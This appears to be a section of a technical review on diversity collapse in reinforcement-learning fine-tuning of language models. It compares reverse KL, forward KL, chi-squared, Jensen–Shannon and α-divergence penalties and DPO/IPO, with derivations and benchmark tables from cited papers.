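The experiments in *Anchored Policy Optimization* are consistent with this account but do not separate it from other explanations. Wang, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 18.8 to 25.1 percent, while the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts (256 or 16, depending on the benchmark) fell from 55.1 to 43.8 percent. They then modified the penalty for mistakes so that it also raised the probability of the tokens most likely under the reference model. Many-attempt success recovered to 47.1 percent with this change and to 47.0 percent with an ordinary KL penalty, so most of the loss remained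 in both cases, and the KL penalty gave lower single-attempt accuracy.

The evidence is better on where in a response the narrowing happens. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) used arithmetic problems with several families of valid solutions to test whether a trained model had stopped starting certain solutions or could no longer finish them. After 275 steps of training with PPO, an algorithm closely related to GRPO, the model completed a solution from a chosen family in 1.8 percent of unassisted samples. When the researchers supplied a minimal opening for that family, the rate rose to 21.2 percent, about as high as when they supplied the whole first calculation. Inserting such an opening into the model's own failed attempts led to a valid solution 17.6 percent of the time.

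Much of what the model seemed to have lost was therefore still available once it had made the first choice. This fits the sampling account, in which a small change at an early branching point removes a whole method from the training data. It also counts against the claim by Wang, Li and colleagues that training permanently discards the model's abilities. A method can become too rare for on-policy training to recover even though the model can still carry out most of its steps.

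## Replacing the reverse-KL penalty with another divergence

Since training tends to lose rare correct answers, an obvious remedy is to penalize the policy heavily for losing them. Forward KL looks suitable because it becomes infinite when the policy gives zero probability to a response that the reference model can produce. Several groups have replaced reverse KL with forward KL or another f-divergence. Their results conflict, and the optimum under each penalty explains only some of the differences.

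### The optimum for any f-divergence

With a general penalty, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) studies this objective for the whole family at once. Adding a little probability to response y raises the first term at the rate r(y) and the penalty at the rate β·f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where f′ is the derivative of f. At the optimum, the difference between these rates is the same for every response that the policy still gives, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would raise J. Calling this common value Λ and solving for the policy gives

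π(y) = π_ref(y) · g( (r(y) − Λ)/β )

where g is the inverse of f′, and Λ takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The function g depends on a response only through its reward, so under every f-divergence, two responses with equal rewards have the same probability ratio as in the reference model. With a 0-or-1 checker, changing the divergence can therefore change how often the optimal policy is wrong, but not how it divides its probability among correct answers.

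Graded rewards are different. For reverse KL, f′(t) = ln t + 1, and its inverse is an exponential, which gives the tilted distribution. For forward KL, f′(t) = −1/t, and the optimum is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

with Λ above the highest reward. For the chi-squared divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 and f′(t) = t − 1, so the optimum is linear in the reward, with a cut-off at zero:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max( 0, 1 + (r(y) − Λ)/β )

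The cut-off exists because f′(0) is only −1, so a large enough reward gap outweighs the penalty for removing a response completely. For both directions of KL, f′(0) is −∞, so every response keeps some probability.

The table gives the odds in favor of the better of two responses when their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9 and each has a reference probability of 0.5.

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
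|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 | weaker response has probability 0 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 | weaker response has probability 0 |

At β = 1, the three penalties have almost the same effect because their functions have the same curvature at t = 1. At β = 0.001, their effects are very different. Under forward KL, a weaker response keeps a fraction of its reference probability roughly equal to β divided by the reward gap, which is 1 percent here. It would appear at least once in 256 samples about 72 percent of the time. Under the other two penalties, it would in practice never appear.

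The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the policy and the reference model with the average of the two. Li and colleagues call it mass-covering, like forward KL, but its optimum is

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (2·exp(2(Λ − r(y))/β) − 1)

which again falls off exponentially with the reward gap. At β = 0.001, the odds are about 10⁸⁷ to 1. Much of that comes from scale, since this divergence has only a quarter of the others' curvature, but even at β = 0.004 the odds are about 10²² to 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, so abandoning a response can only cost so much.

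### Very rare responses

Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a billion, and all the others have a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the optimum under reverse KL gives the rare response a probability of about 0.00002. Its probability is 11 in a billion under chi-squared and 0.9 under forward KL.

The forward-KL penalty, which is supposed to be mass-covering, therefore allows by far the greatest concentration here. Shrinking everything else to a tenth of its reference probability adds ln 10 = 2.3 nats of forward KL, a penalty of 0.23 after multiplying by β, and raises the reward by 0.9. The same policy has a reverse KL of 18.3 nats, for which the penalty would be 1.83.

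*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) treats this freedom as an advantage because it lets the policy reach solutions that the base model rarely produces. That is reasonable if the reward is reliable. With a learned reward model, however, a very high score on a very rare response may be an error.

The chi-squared penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the estimated reward, not to prevent diversity collapse. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) considers training on a fixed set of human comparisons between responses from the reference model. The comparisons provide little information about responses that the reference model rarely gives, so the policy can drift towards those responses and exploit errors in their estimated reward. The paper measures this risk with a coverage coefficient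 C, the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses. The chi-squared divergence equals (C − 1)/2, so penalizing it limits C directly. If the policy always gives a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, C is a million, but the reverse KL is only 13.8.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with their penalty, the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. Without such caution, the number depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. They therefore argue for chi-squared as a way to rely less on the reward where data are scarce. The chi-squared optimum can be less varied than the tilted distribution, as the two-response example shows.

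### Direct preference methods with other divergences

In 2023, Chaoqi Wang and colleagues proposed f-DPO, which extends DPO to other divergences, motivated by the view that reverse KL reduces diversity. Rearranging the general optimum gives r(y) = β·f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + Λ, and Λ cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. f-DPO therefore replaces the log-ratio in the DPO loss with f′, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes.

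This substitution fails when chi-squared is the only penalty, because a response at the cut-off could have any of a range of rewards. Huang and colleagues add a reverse-KL term, so the derivative contains both the ratio and its logarithm, and no response's probability reaches exactly zero. With equal weights on the two terms, the odds in the two-response example at β = 0.001 would still be about 10⁴² to 1.

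### Why a forward-KL penalty is not a forward-KL fit

"Mass-covering" describes the result of fitting a policy to a fixed target h by forward KL. If each response has its own logit, a step of that fit changes the logit of y in proportion to h(y) − π(y). With a reward and a forward-KL penalty, the change is instead proportional to

π(y)·(r(y) − V) + β·(π_ref(y) − π(y))

where V is the policy's average reward. Matching the two would require a target such as h(y) = π_ref(y) + π(y)·(r(y) − V)/β, which moves whenever the policy does. This explains the earlier result from GX-Chen and colleagues that no fixed target works, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward.

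As in ordinary reward training, the first term is tiny for a good response to which the policy assigns almost no probability. The second term pulls that probability back up, but β scales down the pull. If the reference probability is 0.5 and β is 0.001, the pull is 0.0005, a thousandth of what it would be if the policy were fitted to the reference model with forward KL alone.

### Code that estimates the wrong gradient

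Some training runs have probably used a different penalty from the one their developers intended. To estimate the reverse KL, trainers draw responses from the policy and commonly average

ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1

This has the correct average and usually varies less from sample to sample than the logarithm alone. Many programs then differentiate the estimate to obtain a gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this is a mistake, because changing the policy also changes which responses it samples. The derivative of the logarithm averages to zero, and the ratio contributes

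−Σ π_ref(y) ∇ ln π(y)

which is the gradient of forward KL. A program that differentiates the logarithm alone therefore applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. Half the squared logarithm is a biased estimate of the divergence, yet differentiating it gives the correct reverse-KL gradient.

Tang and Munos identify the faulty pattern in the published pseudocode for GRPO and in two open-source libraries, TRL and Open Instruct. In a small test where they could calculate both optima, a policy trained with this pattern converged to the forward-KL optimum, not to the tilted distribution.

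Language-model training code usually applies the penalty token by token. The faulty gradient then becomes the gradient of forward KL between next-token distributions, but with prefixes sampled from the policy, whereas forward KL between whole responses would use prefixes from the reference model. According to Tang and Munos, this token-level version doesn't match the gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses.

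### Experiments with forward KL and Jensen–Shannon

The best-known evidence for changing the divergence comes from Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), which Li and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. They first sample eight responses to each training prompt from the starting model. Prompts that the model solves at least six times (seven for Qwen models) form a "near-perfect" set, and most of the rest form an exploration set. They then train on the exploration set with the ordinary reward and no penalty, and on the near-perfect set with only a loss that measures divergence from the starting model on a stored correct response.

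With forward KL, minimizing this loss is the same as raising the log-probability of the stored response. DPH-RL therefore mixes reward training with supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers, which Li and colleagues describe as rehearsal. The objection from GX-Chen and colleagues doesn't apply to these prompts, because without a reward the loss is a forward-KL fit to a fixed target.

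For the database-query task described earlier, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Bird dataset. They tested it on Bird, on Spider, another query benchmark, and on six mathematics benchmarks that the training did not cover. The mathematics column averages success over 8, 16 or 64 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

| | Bird, most probable answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
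|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Both versions of DPH-RL beat GRPO in every column, although their pass@16 on the two query benchmarks stayed below the starting model's. The Bird results don't support Li and colleagues' claim that reverse KL is a primary cause of collapse. Reverse KL recovered more than half of the pass@16 that GRPO had lost there and scored almost the same as forward KL. Three α-divergences between forward and reverse KL scored lower than both, at 69.1, 69.8 and 70.4. The large differences appear on Spider and mathematics, where the results mainly reflect how much the model forgot.

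### An experiment that favored reverse KL

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on mathematics. Their method, FRPO, corrects a flaw in token-level penalties that Tang and Munos also describe. An early token affects the divergence of everything that follows, but the usual penalty is calculated for each token alone. FRPO therefore sums the log-ratios from each token to the end of the response, multiplies the sum by β, and subtracts the result from that token's advantage.

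Yao and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 12,000 mathematics problems. Reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six benchmarks, including MATH500, where it scored 84.8 percent against 75.6 percent for forward KL. Forward KL was ahead only on AIME25, a set of competition problems, with 18.9 percent against 11.8 percent. They suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

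This result is fragile. Subtracting a rough average from the penalty, a change meant to improve the training signal, lowered reverse KL's score to 68.3 percent on MATH500 and raised it to 19.9 percent on AIME25. The top-scoring divergence changed on both benchmarks. The reported error ranges come from resampling the test responses and don't cover variation between training runs.

FRPO's results with a larger model are more convincing. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, FRPO with reverse KL had a higher pass@16 than GRPO without a penalty on all six benchmarks, including AIME24 (63.9 versus 53.1 percent). A model trained with a reverse-KL penalty can therefore have a higher pass@16 than one trained without a penalty, though FRPO's correction for later tokens may have contributed as much to the gain as the divergence did.

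### What could reconcile the results

The most likely explanation is the source of the samples. DPH-RL uses stored responses from the starting model, so an answer that the policy has nearly lost still appears in training, and forward KL still pushes its probability back up at full strength. Yao and colleagues estimate forward KL from the policy's own responses, weighting each by π_ref/π. If an answer has a probability of 0.5 under the reference model and 0.0001 under the policy, it appears about once in 10,000 samples, with a weight of 5,000. Until it appears, the estimate doesn't show that the answer is missing. Neither study isolates this factor.

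The choice of rehearsal data mattered more on Bird than the direction of KL. Using the Jensen–Shannon version, Li and colleagues rehearsed only the 692 prompts that the starting model solved in all eight attempts, with all eight responses to each, and pass@16 was 73.5 percent. When they applied both the reward and the rehearsal loss to all 8,958 prompts, pass@16 rose to 76.6 percent, above the starting model's, but accuracy on the most probable answer fell to 57.4 percent, below GRPO's.

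The anchor can also be something other than the starting model. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) penalizes divergence from a proxy built from the current policy, and reports that forward KL performed much better than reverse KL. It attributes the difference to reverse KL forcing the policy to imitate the proxy too closely, even though the proxy is only a rough guide.

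Li and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.01 for reverse KL, but their best Jensen–Shannon result used 0.2. They kept the reverse-KL weight low because above 0.02 the model learned no better than with DAPO, a GRPO variant with no penalty. At 0.01, Jensen–Shannon scored only 68.1 percent on pass@16, well below reverse KL at the same weight. DPH-RL can use a large weight because it never applies the penalty and the reward to the same prompt.

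Even with the same β, the penalty's relative strength can vary. Yao and colleagues show that GRPO maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A small gain in p then counts five times as much at 99 percent success as at 50 percent, so a fixed penalty is relatively weaker on problems the model almost always solves.

The results conflict partly because the papers measured success differently. Yao and colleagues tested mathematics after training on mathematics, so they could not detect the forgetting of other skills, where DPH-RL had its clearest advantage. But Li and colleagues also trained on mathematics, and forward KL still outperformed reverse KL on mathematics tests. For Llama, average success over many attempts was 54.4 percent with forward KL and 49.6 percent with reverse KL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages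 were 70.4 and 68.0 percent, and that whole gap comes from five problems in the two 30-problem AIME sets.

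## Fitting a chosen target with other divergences

A penalty against the reference model sets the target distribution only indirectly, so changing the penalty changes the target. In distribution matching, developers specify the target distribution first, then choose a divergence to measure the policy's distance from it. The target stays the same when the divergence changes, which makes it easier to see whether the divergence itself causes diversity collapse.

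Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, separate the problem of defining a target from that of training a model to approximate it. They build on work by Khalifa and colleagues from 2021, which allowed targets that describe a model's output as a whole, such as an equal number of men and women among the people it mentions. Such a target has the form

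p(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y) )

where each φᵢ measures a feature of the text, and the weights λᵢ make the average of each feature match the desired value. If a model writes 1 three times as often as 2, for example, a weight of ln 3 on writing 2 makes the two equally likely.

For tasks with a checker, Kruszewski and colleagues choose the filtered model p*, which is the reference model with its incorrect responses removed.

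### An infinite distance

The tilted distribution G approaches the filtered model as β goes to 0, but Dymetman shows that this is true in only one direction of KL. If the reference model is correct with probability p₀, the forward KL shrinks to zero:

KL(p*‖G) = ln( 1 + e^(−1/β) · (1 − p₀)/p₀ )

For the prime-number prompt with β = 0.1, this is 0.000015. The reverse KL, KL(G‖p*), is infinite at every positive β because G assigns a tiny probability to the wrong answer, 27, and p* assigns it zero.

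An ordinary language model gives every string some probability, including incorrect responses, which have zero probability under the filtered model. Its reverse KL to the filtered model is therefore infinite, whether it is wrong once in a billion attempts or every time, so training cannot use reverse KL to distinguish these cases. Forward KL averages only over correct responses and is normally finite for a language model.

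Ordinary reward training avoids the infinity by using G as its target. When β is small, a policy with success rate μ has a reverse KL to G of approximately

KL(π‖π_ref) − ln(1/p₀) + (1 − μ)/β

The last term outweighs the others as β shrinks, so a policy that does not fully match G gains more by removing errors than by keeping rare correct answers. Dymetman calls the infinite distance a structural impossibility, but it need not cause collapse, because G nearly matches the filtered model when β is small.

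### How the divergence weights each sample

Khalifa and colleagues minimized forward KL with an algorithm called distributional policy gradients (DPG). It draws responses from the policy and corrects for the difference between policy and target with a weight:

∇KL(p*‖π) = −E_{y∼π}[ (p*(y)/π(y)) · ∇ ln π(y) ]

An ordinary policy gradient has the same form, with the reward in place of the ratio p*(y)/π(y). The ratio is large for a correct response that the policy produces too rarely, and zero for a wrong one.

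Go and colleagues extend DPG to every f-divergence. Differentiating Σ p(y) f(π(y)/p(y)) gives each sample a weight of −f′(π(y)/p(y)). A wrong answer's weight is 0 under forward KL, −0.69 under Jensen–Shannon and −∞ under reverse KL. Subtracting the average weight from each sample's weight reduces noise and makes wrong answers less likely even under forward KL.

Kruszewski and colleagues apply this to the α-divergences, which run from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Their method, α-DPG, gives each sample the weight

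(p*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

and then subtracts the average over the other samples for the same problem. The table shows the weights for the prime-number prompt, minus their average under the policy. The policy already favors 23 far more than the filtered model does.

| Response | Policy | Filtered model | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 | Ordinary 0-or-1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.90 | 0.667 | −0.26 | −0.13 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
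| 29 | 0.05 | 0.333 | 5.67 | 3.22 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| 27 | 0.05 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.93 | −0.950 | −0.950 |

At α = 0, training makes 23 less likely even though it is correct, because the policy already produces it too often. At α = 0.999, the weights are almost the same as those for an ordinary reward, because raising any positive ratio to the tiny power 1 − α gives a number close to 1, which leaves only the distinction between correct and incorrect.

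A low α requires large weights when the policy gives an answer far less probability than the target does. If the target probability is 1/3 and the policy's is 0.0001, the forward-KL weight is about 3,300. Kruszewski and colleagues found training unstable at α = 0.5 and below without a limit on the weights, so they cap the weights at 10. The cap reduces this answer's average contribution to the update (its probability times its weight) from about 0.33 to 0.001. Low-α training is therefore better at keeping common answers from becoming more dominant than at recovering an answer that has almost disappeared.

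### Fine-tuning on filtered samples

A simpler way to fit the filtered model is to fine-tune on the reference model's correct responses. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this also minimizes forward KL. The policy's probability cancels from the DPG gradient, leaving

Σ p*(y) ∇ ln π(y) = (1/p₀) · E_{y∼π_ref}[ v(y) · ∇ ln π(y) ]

where v(y) is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 1/p₀.

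That constant makes no difference on a single problem, but p₀ varies between problems. When fine-tuning uses every correct sample, a problem that the reference model solves 50 percent of the time gets 50 times as much weight as one it solves 1 percent of the time. Keeping the same number of correct samples per problem would remove this bias.

As with rehearsal in DPH-RL, answers that the policy has nearly lost still appear in the data, so fine-tuning never needs the large weights of DPG. However, the reference model produces many incorrect responses that must be discarded, and the policy can overfit to a fixed set of samples. DPG instead draws fresh samples from a policy that becomes more accurate during training.

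### Wrong answers against missing answers

Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the α-divergence from the filtered model splits exactly into a penalty for wrong answers and a penalty for getting the proportions of correct answers wrong. If the policy is correct with probability μ and its distribution among correct answers is π⁺, then for α between 0 and 1

D_α(π, p*) = (1 − μ^α)/(α(1 − α)) + μ^α · D_α(π⁺, p*)

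On the prime-number prompt, one policy might give both primes in the right proportions but be wrong 10 percent of the time, while another always answers 23. At α = 0.25, their divergences are 0.14 and 1.40, so the policy that keeps both primes is closer to the target. At α = 0.999, the divergences are 100 and 0.41, so the policy that always answers 23 is far closer.

For α near 1, multiplying the divergence by 1 − α gives approximately

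(1 − μ) + (1 − α) · KL(π⁺‖p*)

In ordinary reward training, β similarly sets how much the proportions matter compared with the error rate, so raising α towards 1 has much the same effect as lowering β towards 0.

### Theorem proving in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, the 7-billion-parameter theorem prover used in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. They took about 10,000 solvable problems, set aside 200 for testing and trained for about three passes over the rest. The reward was 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise. They sampled four proofs per problem at each step in most training runs, and 256 per test problem in the evaluation. The table includes a measure of how much the premises (the lemmas and theorems cited) varied across attempted proofs.

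| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Entropy of premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
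| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

As α rises, the model proves more theorems on the first attempt but generally fewer in 256 attempts. At α = 0.999 it behaves much like GRPO, as expected from the weights. All α-DPG runs have the same target, so the target cannot explain this trade-off.

The gains in coverage over the best alternatives are small. One test problem is half a percentage point, so α = 0.25 solves three more problems than GRPO with a strong reverse-KL penalty, and 15 more than GRPO without that penalty. The bonus for unlikely proofs, also from *Rewarding the Unlikely*, gives almost the same scores as α = 0.9. Scores also vary erratically between neighboring settings. Pass@256 falls from 86.0 at α = 0.96 to 81.5 at α = 0.97, then rises to 83.5 at α = 0.98.

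Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted the test problems by success rate. They called a problem easy if at least 80 percent of attempts succeeded, medium from 20 to 80 percent, hard below 20 percent, and unsolved if no attempt succeeded. For the starting model, 64 problems were easy, 64 medium, 45 hard and 27 unsolved.

| Change from the starting model | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium to easy | 26 | 53 |
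| Hard to easy | 0 | 14 |
| Hard to medium | 14 | 10 |
| Unsolved to solved | 7 | 6 |
| Solved to unsolved | 3 | 16 |

The model solved almost the same number of previously unsolved problems in both settings, so nearly all the difference in pass@256 comes from problems it stopped solving. Of the 16 it stopped solving at α = 0.999, 14 had been hard and 2 medium. GRPO showed the same polarization, and on one problem it produced the same proof 16 times in a row.

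The main evidence comes from one task and one base model, a limit that Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that a low α makes the model follow the checker less closely. This carries little risk in theorem proving, where Lean rejects bad proofs, but could matter more when the checker enforces limits on a model's behavior.

### Matching a target within a group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, propose Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which builds a small target from each group of samples that GRPO draws. Response i has the target share

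pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

where τ is a temperature. DMPO computes the policy's share qᵢ in the same way from each response's average log-probability per token. It then adds the mean squared difference between the shares to the GRPO loss.

This changes the target as well as the divergence. The reference model's probabilities do not appear in pᵢ, so all correct responses in a group have equal target shares, whereas the filtered model would keep their ratios under the reference model. An improvement over GRPO could therefore come from the new target rather than the new divergence.

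DMPO also approximates forward KL only loosely. The forward-KL gradient stays bounded as a share qᵢ approaches zero, because the large factor pᵢ/qᵢ multiplies a derivative that contains qᵢ, and the two cancel to leave qᵢ − pᵢ. Li, Li and colleagues expected this gradient to explode, so they chose squared error instead. The squared-error gradient keeps the factor qᵢ, so it fades for a neglected response, much as the reverse-KL gradient does.

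Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also hides large differences in likelihood. Two 500-token responses with average log-probabilities of −0.20 and −0.21 have target shares of 50.2 and 49.8 percent, although the first is about 150 times as likely as the second. A correct answer that never appears in a group has no target share.

Li, Li and colleagues tested DMPO on optimization problems, such as route planning, that have many valid solutions but few close to the best. DMPO scored 43.9 percent for solution quality, compared with 40.1 percent for GRPO. When the problems were presented as images, DMPO scored 43.1 percent and GRPO 38.4 percent. The researchers also report gains of about 2 percent in mathematical reasoning. The better solutions suggest that the model kept exploring, but these scores do not measure variety directly.

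*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to image generators, weighting each sampled image by the logarithm of the ratio of its target share to its policy share. The paper describes the method as mass-covering, a property of forward KL. But in the general formula from Go and colleagues, this is the weight for reverse KL, apart from a constant, when the samples come from the policy. *TMPO* reports 9.1 percent more diversity than the best earlier methods. If the gain comes from the objective, a broader target is a more likely explanation than a switch to forward KL.

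### Whether the target or the divergence is at fault

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the cause of diversity loss lies in the divergence, "not in the target distribution itself". They add that the divergence matters because gradient descent has to approximate the target with a restricted family of models. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target is already concentrated under common settings, such as a small β and equal verifiable rewards.

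The disagreement depends partly on the rewards. When responses have different rewards and β is small, the target is narrow, so fitting it more accurately cannot restore variety, whichever divergence is used. GX-Chen and colleagues are right about this case. Kruszewski and colleagues consider only 0-or-1 rewards, for which the target keeps the ratios between the reference model's probabilities for correct answers.

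When rewards are equal, the two groups disagree about whether keeping those ratios counts as preserving diversity. But even if the target favors one correct method over another by 99 to 1, a model that matched it would have a 92 percent chance of using the rare method at least once in 256 correct samples. If a trained model never uses it, something beyond the target is probably responsible.

The penalty strength β also plays a different role in each argument. With graded rewards, it determines how narrow the target is. With 0-or-1 rewards, lowering β below about 0.05 hardly changes the target, but it penalizes errors more heavily relative to lost variety when the policy falls short of the target. This helps explain why GRPO with β = 0.1 kept its coverage in the Lean experiment even though it used reverse KL. The direction of KL alone therefore cannot determine whether a model collapses.

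Both arguments also depend on whether training reaches the optimum. If it does, every divergence that can be used with a given target leads to the same policy, and Kruszewski and colleagues' explanation does not apply. The Lean runs seem to have stopped far short of the optimum. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would solve more than 99 percent of the time any problem that the starting model solves at least 1 percent of the time, but average pass@1 was 60.7 percent. The test problems were new to the model, so imperfect generalization probably explains part of the gap.

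A forward-KL penalty can fail to prevent collapse even if a forward-KL fit to the filtered model succeeds, so GX-Chen and colleagues' results with such a penalty do not establish whether the fit would succeed.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward itself, and proposes dividing each reward by the policy's probability of that outcome. If training treats that probability as a constant when taking the gradient, this quotient is the forward-KL weight for a target proportional to the reward. The remedy therefore changes both the target and the divergence, so if it works, either change could be the reason.

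Researchers can use a checker to separate the two explanations on a given problem. They can draw samples from the reference model, discard the incorrect ones, and compare the variety that remains with that of the trained model's correct samples. Any variety missing from both was already missing from the target. If only the trained model lacks it, the loss came from training or from the model's inability to represent the target. On the Lean test set, the 16 problems lost at α = 0.999 are in the second category, because the filtered model would still solve them.

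### Raising α during training

Kruszewski and colleagues give two reasons why the choice of divergence could matter when a policy falls short of its target. A restricted family of models may have a different best policy under each divergence, or the divergence may change the path that gradient descent takes. To tell which, they propose, as future work, starting training with a low α and gradually raising it. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the path probably matters. If the two models end up equally varied, the limit is probably the best policy available at high α.

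The closest existing evidence comes from Dymetman's small model, where a warm start helped the version that could represent its target exactly. This supports the path explanation, but the experiment changed β instead of α and had only 27 possible responses.

Go and colleagues provide further evidence in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 13 tasks with several kinds of target, training with Jensen–Shannon divergence often gave better results than training with forward KL, sometimes even when they measured the results by forward KL. If both runs had reached the best policy available to the model, the forward-KL run would have scored at least as well on that measure. The path of training must therefore have affected the result in those cases.

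Raising α would still need a long final phase at the high value, because much of the narrowing can happen late in training, as it did in the three-answer example. A run that spent only a short time at α = 0.999 might keep its variety only because training ended before the narrowing happened.

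## What direct preference methods optimize

DPO has the same tilted target distribution as RLHF, but it learns only from pairs of responses that people or another model have already compared. How closely it matches the target and how much variety it preserves depend on how much of a distribution such comparisons can determine.

### From the tilted distribution to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the formula for the tilted distribution, G(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and solve it for the reward:

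r(y) = β ln( G(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which a judge's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Z is the same for both responses, so the term β ln Z cancels. This is what makes the method practical, because computing Z would mean summing over every possible response. Putting the policy in the place of G gives the probability that the policy implicitly assigns to the judge's choice, and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻,

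h = ln( π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) ) − ln( π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) )

loss = −ln σ(β·h)

The change in ln π(y⁺) from its value under the reference model, minus the same change for ln π(y⁻), is h. It is zero at the start of training, when the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Each gradient step pushes ln π(y⁺) up and ln π(y⁻) down with the same weight, β·σ(−βh), which shrinks as h grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weight.

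*Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that any reward function can be put in the DPO form by adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt. This shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy whenever some set of finite rewards minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, and the optimum is unique only if the comparisons link all the responses that the reference model can give. If a dataset has only one judged pair per prompt, no finite rewards minimize the loss, and the comparisons don't link all the responses.

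### When one response wins every comparison

Suppose 80 percent of people would prefer one response to another. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is then ln 4 ≈ 1.39. But if only one person compares them, the response that person picks has won every comparison, and even with three people, the better response wins all three comparisons 51 percent of the time. When a response wins every comparison, its best-fitting probability of winning is 1, which the logistic function σ reaches only when the reward gap is infinite.

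Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that no value of β can offset an infinite gap. The log-odds in the tilted distribution contain the gap divided by β, which is infinite for every β, so the optimal policy never gives the losing response. In a run of finite length, β still affects how far the policy moves. To reduce the loss to 0.01, h must reach 4.6 nats at β = 1 and 46 nats at β = 0.1. Stopping early can leave the losing response with some probability, but that probability then depends on the length of training as well as β.

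RLHF has the same infinite optimum in theory. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, it is less affected in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which then underfits the comparisons and produces finite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit.

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a bounded reward: the probability that a response beats another one drawn at random. Two such rewards can never differ by more than 1. On a dataset of pairs, minimizing the IPO loss means minimizing

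( h − 1/(2β) )²

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, while IPO's loss starts to rise once h passes 1/(2β). If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and one always wins, IPO's optimal odds are e^(1/(2β)) to 1. This is 1.6 to 1 at β = 1, 148 to 1 at β = 0.1, and about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 at β = 0.01. Unlike in DPO, β still limits the odds in this case, but a small β makes the winner nearly certain.

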